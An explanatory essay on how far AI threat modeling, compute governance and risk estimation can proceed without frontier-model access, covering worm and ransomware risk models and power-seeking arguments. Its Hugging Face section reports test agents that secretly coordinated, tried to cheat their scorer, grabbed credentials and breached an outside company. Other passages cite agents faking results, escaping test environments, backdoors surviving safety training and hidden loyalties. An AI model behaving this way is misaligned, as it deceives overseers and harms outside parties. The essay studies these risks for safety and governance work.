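# AI threat modeling, governance design and strategy research without access to frontier models

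## What counts as access, and what is already public?

Threat modeling, governance design and strategy research are branches of work on AI risk in which researchers usually don't train or test models. They write proposed rules, forecasts, comparisons of plans, and accounts of how a harm could come about. Most of the systems they write about belong to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models among the most capable so far. These companies publish some facts about their models and keep others private. Whether an organization that cares about safety needs to build such models, or get special access to them, depends partly on how much this research can achieve without either.

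A threat model sets out who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what stands in the way. For example, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes seven ways in which giving outside evaluators access to a company's models could go wrong, including theft of the model and compromise of an evaluator's login. Compute governance design deals with rules for the computing power behind AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) cites compute governance as an academic idea that has informed national legislation.

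A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety-case template is the same argument with the evidence left blank. For example, a template might argue that a model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack because such an attack requires a listed set of skills, and on a test of each the model scored below a figure to be filled in later. Forecasters extrapolate from past trends. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 used about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2, guessed that the largest training runs would grow another thousandfold over five years, and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade above 10%. Strategy researchers compare courses of action. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) suggested that giving outside safety groups access to the companies'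 best models might be worth more than a tenfold increase in those groups' staff.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and it is the usual measure of a training run's size. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a model with its safety filters off, used by a patient specialist, may do things that the public version refuses to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models or follow progress over years. Many capability evaluations consist of running a benchmark, while others are one-off trials that specialists design for a single model.

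### Studying a model, using it, and knowing about it

"Access" to a model can mean different things. Study access is permission to test or examine the model, from sending it prompts to inspecting its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Use access is permission to use the model as a tool for one's own research. Access to internal information covers whatever the developer has not published, such as training compute, results from unreleased models, incidents and staff practice.

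Access to study a model doesn't always include access to use it for other work. In the discussion under Nardo's post, one commenter pointed out that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had publicly described receiving GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails for a pre-release evaluation. Someone replied that "access" there might mean access to study the model or access to use it. Permission to probe a model for dangerous abilities need not include permission to let it write METR's own software. Another commenter argued that the ideal terms also differ, since people studying a model care much more about retraining it and seeing its internals. People who want it to do work worry about price, rate limits, refusals and, most of all according to Nardo, models that the companies never release.

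Discussions of study access often include internal information. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), for example, lists internal test results and training compute as access requirements alongside fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). But a researcher can have ample study access without any internal information, or the reverse. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes a case in which an author's explanation of a model's behaviour depended on the assumption that the model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of answers. After publication, several credible sources supplied evidence that it had never had such training. The developer could have settled the matter in one sentence, which more prompting probably would not have done.

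Researchers in this area are at least as likely to lack information from inside companies as access to models. Someone estimating how much AI speeds up work inside a company could learn more from one table of how the staff spend their time than from a month of querying public models.

### Levels of study access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on chosen data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the internals, including the intermediate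 values the network computes (activations) and the signals that guide its training (gradients), and allows fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluator specifies.

They then combine these depths with amounts of information and time to make three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Examples of information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusal training | System prompt; topics in the training data; the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
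| AL2 | Grey-box | Detailed description of the company's test methods; settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports and transcripts; detailed breakdown of datasets | More than 20 business days |

The levels are an attempt to define "appropriate" access, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have without defining it. In practice, access has fallen short of even the lowest level. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week. Charnock and colleagues also knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

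Hurel and colleagues count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat information as a separate axis from access to the model. Separating the two is better here, because a forecaster may need the documents and have no use for the gradients. Information and model access also can't replace each other. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which an evaluator would struggle to find by prompting even with the entire training set.

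In 2023, Bucknall and Trager coded 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access researchers need. In 32 of the papers, the researchers studied models that they or their organization had built. In 22 they used open-source models, and in only 6 did they work purely through an API, the programming interface through which a company lets outsiders query its model. Evaluators mostly got by with prompting, but interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a network arrives at its outputs, needed to read and alter its internals. Seven interviewees brought up abilities that appear only in large models and were hard to study on the open models available then. Eight complained of missing information about the models they queried. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so the complaint about studying large-model abilities is now more out of date than the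 one about missing information.

Bucknall and Trager sorted all 66 papers into alignment, evaluation, interpretability and robustness. They did not ask what a threat modeler or a drafter of compute rules needs, so their figures are not evidence on that question.

### What the public record holds

The public record is everything an outsider can lawfully consult: research papers, system cards (developers' descriptions of a new model and its test results), company filings, press reports, satellite images of data centers, and published results from models that anyone can rent or download. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' disclosures, companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks but say little about the methods. They disclose least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects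 of their models after release.

The information a threat model needs is often a published test result, but someone drafting a compute threshold may have to estimate training compute, the quantity the rule is about. Withholding such details is an old practice by the field's standards. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Bucknall and Trager quote, omitted training compute, model size, hardware and data, citing competition and safety.

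The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's web page (which gives the 2025 average as 41), lists new indicators, stricter criteria for several old ones, and four companies among the thirteen that had never been scored before. The two averages are therefore not directly comparable. Disclosure also got worse at some companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 report significantly late. IBM scored 95, so near-complete disclosure is evidently feasible for a company that isn't competing to build the most capable model, but this is only weak evidence that it is feasible for the companies that are.

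### Anthropic's argument for frontier models

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that a major reason it exists is its belief that safety research has to be done on frontier systems. It gave four reasons for this belief. The most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as debate (in which AI systems argue against each other to help people supervise them), work only on large models. Researchers have to see how methods and properties change with scale, because the worry is about future models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

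On their own, the four grounds support giving safety researchers access to frontier models. Anthropic adds in a footnote that API access is not enough, because interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require developing AI systems in house. With that addition, the grounds support founding a company that builds frontier models.

Bucknall and Trager's interviews, from the same year, offer evidence for both sides. One researcher wanted to study how a model keeps track of what "x" and "y" stand for, and found that large open models could barely do it while GPT-4 did it easily, which is a small example of Anthropic's first ground. But interpretability researchers were doing most of their work on toy models, because none of their techniques worked yet on the largest ones. Anthropic itself planned to study deception by training it into small models too weak to be dangerous.

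The research that Anthropic names is all experimental:

- mechanistic interpretability
- scalable oversight, or supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge
- process-oriented learning, which rewards a model's steps instead of its results
- understanding how models generalize from their training
- testing for dangerous failure modes
- societal impacts and evaluations

The list does not include threat modeling, compute rules, safety-case templates, forecasting or strategy. The argument's premise is about "empirical safety research", so read literally, it does not cover them. The closest item is the last one, which Anthropic describes as informing its work on policy and governance.

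A looser argument in the same essay does apply to them. Anthropic holds that the space of possible systems, failures and remedies is hard to explore "from the armchair alone", and that a theorist may fixate on problems that never arise while missing large ones that do. For example, researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds that neural networks might get stuck during training in local minima, settings that no small adjustment improves. This turned out to matter far less than they feared, but adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool a network, took them by surprise. Anyone who builds a threat model from theory alone should expect both kinds of error.

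Still, evidence can correct armchair reasoning, and a lot of evidence about AI is public. Anthropic described the facts behind its own forecast as "available to anyone". These were the gaps in compute and performance between known models, the published scaling laws that relate the two, and trends in cost and spending. Anthropic said that most of the disagreement inside the company was about what a given jump in compute would achieve. The claim that the facts were available to anyone needs some discounting, because the compute figures were best estimates given without details, and the staff's intuitions came from daily familiarity with the systems. An outsider could have built the same forecast but might have trusted it less.

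### Sorting a study's inputs

Whether a piece of research needs access therefore turns on its particular inputs, and one can check them one by one. List everything the conclusion relies on. For each item, ask what an outsider must have in order to obtain it, and put it in the least demanding class that will do:

1. Reasoning alone: definitions, logic, mathematics.
2. The public record.
3. Tests on publicly available models, meaning new experiments on anything a person can rent or download.
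4. Internal information, including results from unreleased models.

The next step is to remove the internal information and check how much of the conclusion still holds. Losing a fact may only widen the range of an estimate, or it may leave the conclusion unsupported. The sorting is valid only as of a given date, because an internal test result becomes public on the day the company publishes it. What an embedded assessor (an outside evaluator working inside a developer) learns there also counts as internal until it is published. Use access has no class of its own, because a better tool changes how fast and how well people work, not what their conclusions rest on.

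Charnock and colleagues used reasoning to distinguish model access, information and time, and to argue that none of these replaces another. They also drew on the text of the Code of Practice, evaluation reports by developers and outside evaluators, and published experiments showing that white-box attacks on open models uncover behaviour that prompting misses, all of which are public. They ran no tests themselves, but an outsider who doubted those experiments could repeat them on open models. Their discussions with experts are hard to classify as public or non-public, because an insider's judgement can draw on unpublished facts without anyone saying so. The same is true of the workshops held by Hurel and colleagues, which included staff of frontier developers.

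Charnock and colleagues did not have information about the access that companies actually give to evaluators, which they name as a limitation. For example, in the comments on Nardo's post, a METR staff member wrote that, to their knowledge, METR had made no public statement about its levels of access. Another commenter corrected this, but only for models on which METR had already published evaluations. The three levels are still usable as a vocabulary without this information. The claim that AL1 matches current best practice and AL2 the state of the art is less well supported, because a single confidential contract unknown to Charnock and colleagues could make it false.

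## How much of a threat model can be built without testing a model?

One can sort the inputs of a threat model in the same way, step by step. A complete threat model names an actor (or an AI system acting on its own), an aim, a pathway from the aim to the harm, the bottleneck that stops most actors on that pathway today, the defences already in place, and the size of the harm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) works through all six steps for one narrow danger, that AI might help people make data-destroying worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Halstead and Righetti, both at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, did this without testing any AI models.

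| Step | What the worm model uses | Class of input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | Five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the strongest states | Public record |
| Aim | Motives behind past worms; incentives for and against releasing one | Public record and reasoning |
| Pathway | Case studies of two attacks in 2017 | Public record |
| Bottleneck | What changed shortly before those attacks | Public record, but tests of a model to find out whether AI removes the bottleneck |
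| Defences | History of software updates and email filtering | Public record |
| Harm | Published damage estimates, which the authors revised | Public record |

The authors also avoided some inputs that AI developers don't have either. They counted only economic damage, partly because estimates of other harms, such as the political effects of espionage, would rely more on classified information.

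### GovAI's worm model

In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, two worms had used them. North Korea released WannaCry, apparently to raise money, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that it did about $1 billion of damage. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread around the world, did about $10 billion. An accidental kill switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

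They treat the leak as a natural experiment. The scarce ingredient had been what they call elite exploits, meaning code that takes control of very widely used software without the victim doing anything. Once some of these were public, the worms followed. Older history points the same way. From 1998 to 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Then Microsoft and other companies improved their updates and email filters, and since 2009 the only worms in the dataset the authors use are WannaCry and NotPetya. (The same dataset credits a 2003 worm called SoBig with $65 billion of damage. The authors consider this a substantial overestimate and rely on the dataset only for the trend.)

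But the leak is weaker evidence than it first appears. The tools were public, but two states built the major worms that used them, so something other than a lack of access to tools may be holding less skilled people back.

To get from this history to an estimate of risk, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from about a million hobbyists to about five leading states. Each class gets two probabilities for the coming year. Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member could launch a data-damaging worm, and willingness is the chance that at least one member would do so if able. Write p for the product of the two. Then:

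expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage of one attack

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. With made-up numbers, if one class has a p of 20%, another 10% and the rest zero, the chance of an attack is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. If a worm would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected loss is $2.8 billion a year.

AI enters the formula through capability. The paper uses the example of a hypothetical study which finds that, with access to frontier AI, a quarter of professional hackers working alone could develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. It then considers how much the expected damage would rise, assuming by default that anyone can download the models and that they have no safeguards.

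The authors made their own estimates and also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents were cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The survey was small: 21 people answered the first wave in the summer of 2025, and 17 answered the second that winter, only 4 of them experts. The authors had recruited whichever experts were easy to reach, and some of these had already commented on drafts. The median estimates of willingness from the second wave look like this:

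| Class of attacker | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State-level teams of about 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State-level teams of about 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

For teams of about ten, the estimates range from 4% to 90%. No test of an AI model could narrow that range, because the disagreement is about what criminal gangs and terrorist groups want. For the two least skilled classes, all the medians are 85% or higher, although individual respondents' answers for every class ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%. If the medians are right, the risk from those two classes depends almost entirely on capability, which AI might change.

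Under the model, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year if the imagined study came true, with wide uncertainty. Respondents who estimated the risk directly, without the formula, gave similarly sized estimates. Their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

Anyone can find a weakness in the formula by reading it. It multiplies a probability about one random member of a class by a probability about the whole class, which works only if all members are equally able. Halstead and Righetti assume they are, but in the imagined study a quarter of a class succeeds and the rest fail. If a quarter of 10,000 lone professionals were capable, the question would be whether any of those 2,500 was willing. Halstead and Righetti write that in retrospect it might have been better to give the number of actors its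 own parameter.

They could get everything from history or a survey except whether the imagined result is true of any actual model. They did not investigate Anthropic's Claude Mythos in depth, and say only that it is difficult to rule out that a freely downloadable Mythos-level model without safeguards would meet the condition. The median expert in their survey had expected AI to reach that point in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Mythos appeared after the survey, and the authors now call both forecasts conservative. Their account of who would launch a worm, and why, has not gone out of date, although the forecasts of AI capability did within months.

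Developers have the opposite problem. They may have a test result and not know what it implies. Halstead and Righetti point out that without a risk model, it is hard to tell whether a weak score on a hacking test means a model is safe, or whether a strong score means it is too dangerous. Even a risk model and test results together don't determine how much risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $1 billion of harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion.

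The model also covers only one route to a destructive worm. Expert reviewers suggested others, including worms that change their own code after release. The paper leaves these out of scope but warns that AI might make them possible sooner. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) describes a demonstration of a similar worm, which looks for any weakness in its target instead of one particular bug. According to Scientific American, the researchers built it in an isolated virtual environment with an AI model that anyone can download. They had to test the worm to show that it worked, but could do so without a developer's permission.

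### Threat models built by argument

Some threat models have no 2017 to draw on. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns AI systems that take power from humanity, which has never happened. Carlsmith, a philosopher, breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power would serve those plans (65%).
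2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power like this, on a scale that causes over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
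6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

Carlsmith tested no model, and much of his argument didn't require it. The second premise rests on economics and the sixth on ethics, and one can argue about the first from public trends. Theory gives a reason to worry that the third is true, because money, access and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a system that plans well and has a slightly wrong objective has an incentive to acquire them. But whether training actually produces such systems, and whether their makers would notice before deploying them, are empirical questions about the systems. Tests on the models of 2022 could not have settled these questions, because the systems he had in mind didn't exist yet.

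Even without tests, the argument forces a critic to say which premise fails, but it doesn't bring people to agreement. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the premises reached overall estimates ranging from far below 1% to above 50%.

Some evidence on the third premise has appeared since, part of it through access to frontier models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the Frontier Risk Report that METR published in May 2026. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of test environments or faking results. These incidents show that companies find systems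 useful enough to run even though the systems sometimes work against them. This gives the third premise some support, but faking a test result is far less extreme than seeking power on a large scale.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, describes how a small group of people could use AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse to help. If AI systems could do their work, a small group could do without them. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, someone could build a secret loyalty into widely used systems, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

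The point about refusal rests on history and reasoning, which are enough to justify some safeguards, such as rules against any one person commanding a military's AI systems. Two empirical premises remain: that AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs, and that a secret loyalty can survive training and escape inspection. Outsiders can partly test the second premise on open models by planting a hidden loyalty and seeing whether other people find it. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a backdoor they had deliberately trained into a model survived later safety training. But outsiders can't learn by prompting a model how many employees at a frontier developer could alter a training run unnoticed, because that information is internal to the company.

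### Dangers that nobody has listed

All of these threat models begin with a danger that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) objects that for frontier AI nobody can list the relevant events in advance. A regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver knows what liver damage looks like and has to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, many of the harms have not been identified, so nobody can assign them a probability. The paper calls it impossible to anticipate all the pathways to extreme risk, which goes further than an earlier paper that had called it difficult. It adds that people tend to assume the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. The worm model is somewhat open to this objection, since most of its evidence comes from past worms.

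Their remedy is to have an agency write a detailed catastrophe scenario and insurance underwriters estimate its probability and cost. The agency adds the result to its running estimate of total risk, publishes both, and writes the next scenario. They take the idea from a US government exercise in which terrorism insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. Underwriters can estimate losses from a scenario that specific. Keeping the two groups separate also guards against panic, because the underwriters are free to give a terrifying scenario a tiny probability.

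The paper includes a formal comparison with an analyst who never speculates. Suppose a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, and this analyst accounts for it only with probability π. She then underestimates the yearly loss by (1 − π)λξ. For a $50 billion event that happens once a century, with π at 20%, she misses 0.8 × 0.01 × $50 billion, or $400 million a year.

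This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The values of λ and ξ are the underwriters' estimates, which have not been checked against real events. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume these average out to zero. In the terrorism exercise, underwriters can at least draw on knowledge of what bombs and radiation do. The probability of an AI scenario will often depend on what some model can do, and underwriters would then need the kind of test result that Halstead and Righetti lacked. The procedure is better suited to adding to the list of dangers, which requires no access to models.

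### What developers publish of their own threat models

Frontier developers could in principle fill some of these gaps, since they have the test results. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, documents that explain how they mean to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

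Risk identification, the part closest to threat modeling, covers classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones, and modeling how a risk turns into harm. The median score for it was 16%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, the gap that concerns Carpenter and colleagues. Plans for containing an AI system that escapes its developer's control were also thin, and mostly described research the companies hoped to do.

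These scores are based only on companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues say may not reflect what a company does. A company with a low score could have detailed threat models that it hasn't published. Stelling and colleagues also say they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their criteria come from a framework that people at their organization, SaferAI, helped to write.

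There are decent reasons to keep some threat models private. A detailed pathway to a disaster can help someone who wants to cause one, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that malicious people could learn from published scenarios. They also suggest keeping some scenarios private because a misaligned AI system that knows which misbehaviour people have prepared for might choose something else. Neither reason explains why a company would withhold a general account of who it is worried about and what it thinks the bottleneck is. GovAI published such an account for worms without giving instructions to anyone. Some companies may have little to withhold, since most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

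### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Comparing what happened with what people had written beforehand gives a rough check on threat modeling.

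OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, which draws on the OpenAI and METR reports, recounts that the agents found a way to leave each other messages in an internal software repository. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Their original aim was to cheat the automatic scorer, because many believed their tasks were impossible. An outside security specialist quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* said that roughly 200 tasks were impossible and that these essentially triggered the incident.

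Earlier documents had described several elements of the July incident. METR's May 2026 report had already recorded agents that escaped from test environments, gained privileges they weren't supposed to have and covered their tracks. That report is the closest match, but METR needed inside information to write it. Carlsmith's general argument partly fits, because the agents acquired internet access and other people's credentials as a means to a better score. But his premises concern deployed systems, and these agents were still inside a test. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had designed safeguards in case copies of a model worked together against their overseers. Greenblatt later became one of the three investigators of the July incident.

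Other elements of the incident are missing from the earlier threat models discussed here. Neither Carlsmith nor Carpenter and colleagues describe hundreds of agents assigning tasks to one another, or an attack on an outside company that starts with a hopeless exam question. Agents also adopted goals from other agents, and when some objected to a task on ethical grounds, others carried on in their place. OpenAI called the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The earlier threat models also deserve only limited credit for what they did match, because "An agent escapes from its test environment" is broad enough to fit many different incidents, and none of these documents said when, at which company or on what scale it would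 happen.

The most specific warning was inside OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that people there first detected the agents' unauthorized activity in May and blocked the access. When the repository broke down under the agents' traffic in early July, the managers handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. No outsider could have known about those messages, but somebody inside who had seen them could have described, by reasoning alone, how agents that leave each other notes could end up planning an attack together.

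## When does a numerical risk estimate need test results?

Halstead and Righetti put a dollar figure on one danger by assuming a test result that nobody had obtained. In December 2025, SaferAI, whose staff helped score developers' safety frameworks, published a more general method, meant to turn scores that AI models have actually achieved into estimates of expected harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

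They complain that developers' frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and never estimate the harm that would follow. Without such an estimate, nobody can work out how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the reduction is enough. US aviation rules, by comparison, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. A numerical prediction is also much easier to refute than a prediction of "significant" harm. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures barely move, its makers know they have something to fix.

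The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. For each factor, pick something measurable that indicates how capable an AI system is, such as a benchmark score.
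5. Ask experts what the factor would become if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers, along with the experts' uncertainty, into a range of estimates of yearly harm.

An outsider can do the first three steps from the public record. Step 4 uses test results, and in step 5 someone has to decide what they mean.

### The arithmetic, with invented numbers

Suppose 100 criminals each try a certain attack twice a year. One attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Expected harm is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. Now give the criminals an AI system that attracts some new attackers, saves everyone time and makes each attempt more likely to work. The uplift factor is the number by which the AI multiplies each quantity. All the figures in this table are invented:

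| Factor | Without AI | Uplift factor | With AI | Source of the baseline | Source of the uplift factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | Police and security-industry reports | Expert judgement; records of misuse |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | Case studies | Expert judgement; records of misuse; timed tests |
| Chance of success | 5% | 1.4 | 7% | Incident statistics | Tests of people working with and without the AI |
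| Damage per success | $1 million | 1 | $1 million | Surveys of victims | Expert judgement |
| Harm per year | $10 million | 2.52 | $25.2 million | | |

The uplift factors multiply to 2.52. On a logarithmic scale, the extra attempts account for 44% of the increase, the better success rate for 36% and the new attackers for 20%. SaferAI uses this calculation to find which factor matters most in each scenario.

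Suppose next that nobody has tested how much the AI raises the success rate, so its uplift factor could be anywhere from 1 (no help) to 3. With everything else fixed, the estimate runs from $18 million to $54 million. Whether the analyst needs the test depends on the decision. If a regulator would act at $15 million, the whole range is above the limit and the test would not change the decision. If the limit is $30 million, she has to know whether the factor is above or below about 1.7, and she can't learn that from more work on the baseline.

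The factors for attackers and attempts are also uncertain. No laboratory test can measure how many people would take up extortion if AI made it easier. Records of actual misuse would help, and AI developers hold some of the best ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Outsiders know these details because Anthropic investigated both cases and chose to publish its findings, but two published cases don't show how many similar ones there were.

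### Ransomware and eight other attacks

SaferAI's nine scenarios range from amateurs redirecting invoice payments by phishing to a leading state's best hackers stealing weapons designs. The most detailed one concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In it, gangs of about ten people attack businesses with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in their public websites. They copy the victim's data before locking it so they can also threaten to publish it.

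Murray and colleagues estimate that ten such gangs each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to get through a series of steps, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Here P(s₂ | s₁) means the chance of succeeding at step 2 given success at step 1. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For instance, in the baseline, attackers have a 65% chance of spreading through the victim's network, a 90% chance of collecting the files they want and an 80% chance of locking them. The chance of getting through all the technical steps is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. The baseline loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

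Small errors compound when an estimate multiplies many probabilities. The ransomware model has nine technical steps that can fail, and guessing 10% too high on each would overestimate the chance of success by a factor of 2.4 (1.1 to the ninth power). AI uplift compounds in the same way, so a modest improvement at each step could be easy to miss and still more than double the number of successful attacks. This is an argument for looking at individual steps.

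No AI developer supplied any of the baseline, but public data can be unreliable. One security company, CrowdStrike, put the average ransom payment in 2024 at $2.73 million, while another, Coveware, put it at about $550,000 in early 2025. Attackers seldom report failed attacks, and many victims don't report successful ones. SaferAI checked its figures by calculating the total ransom income they implied for all gangs. The result, about $600 million a year, is reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. However, this checks only the product of several factors, and errors in individual factors can cancel out.

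The authors needed benchmark scores for the scenarios with AI, and again used published ones. They looked at more than 20 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people for finding flaws. In late 2025, the best published results they used were 55% on Cybench, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, from an OpenAI coding agent.

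They then asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part in a Delphi study, in which people estimate separately, discuss their reasons and estimate again. Nine agreed. A typical question was how likely a gang would be to gain access to a network if it had an AI system that could solve BountyBench tasks up to a certain difficulty. The ransomware scenario alone needed 50 answers from each expert in each round, and the exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, they used simulated experts, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five specialists with different backgrounds. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts.

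A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers. In each of 100,000 repetitions, it picked one expert at random, drew a random value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplied the values. The results form a distribution of yearly harm. Because each repetition used only one expert's answers, an optimist's low estimates were never mixed with a pessimist's high ones.

These are the results for ransomware against small businesses, with the simulated experts supplying the figures for AI:

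| Attackers' AI | Central estimate, per year | 5th to 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $102 million (simple multiplication) | |
| Best of late 2025 | $103 million (most likely value) | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
| Solves every task in both benchmarks | $196 million (most likely value) | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

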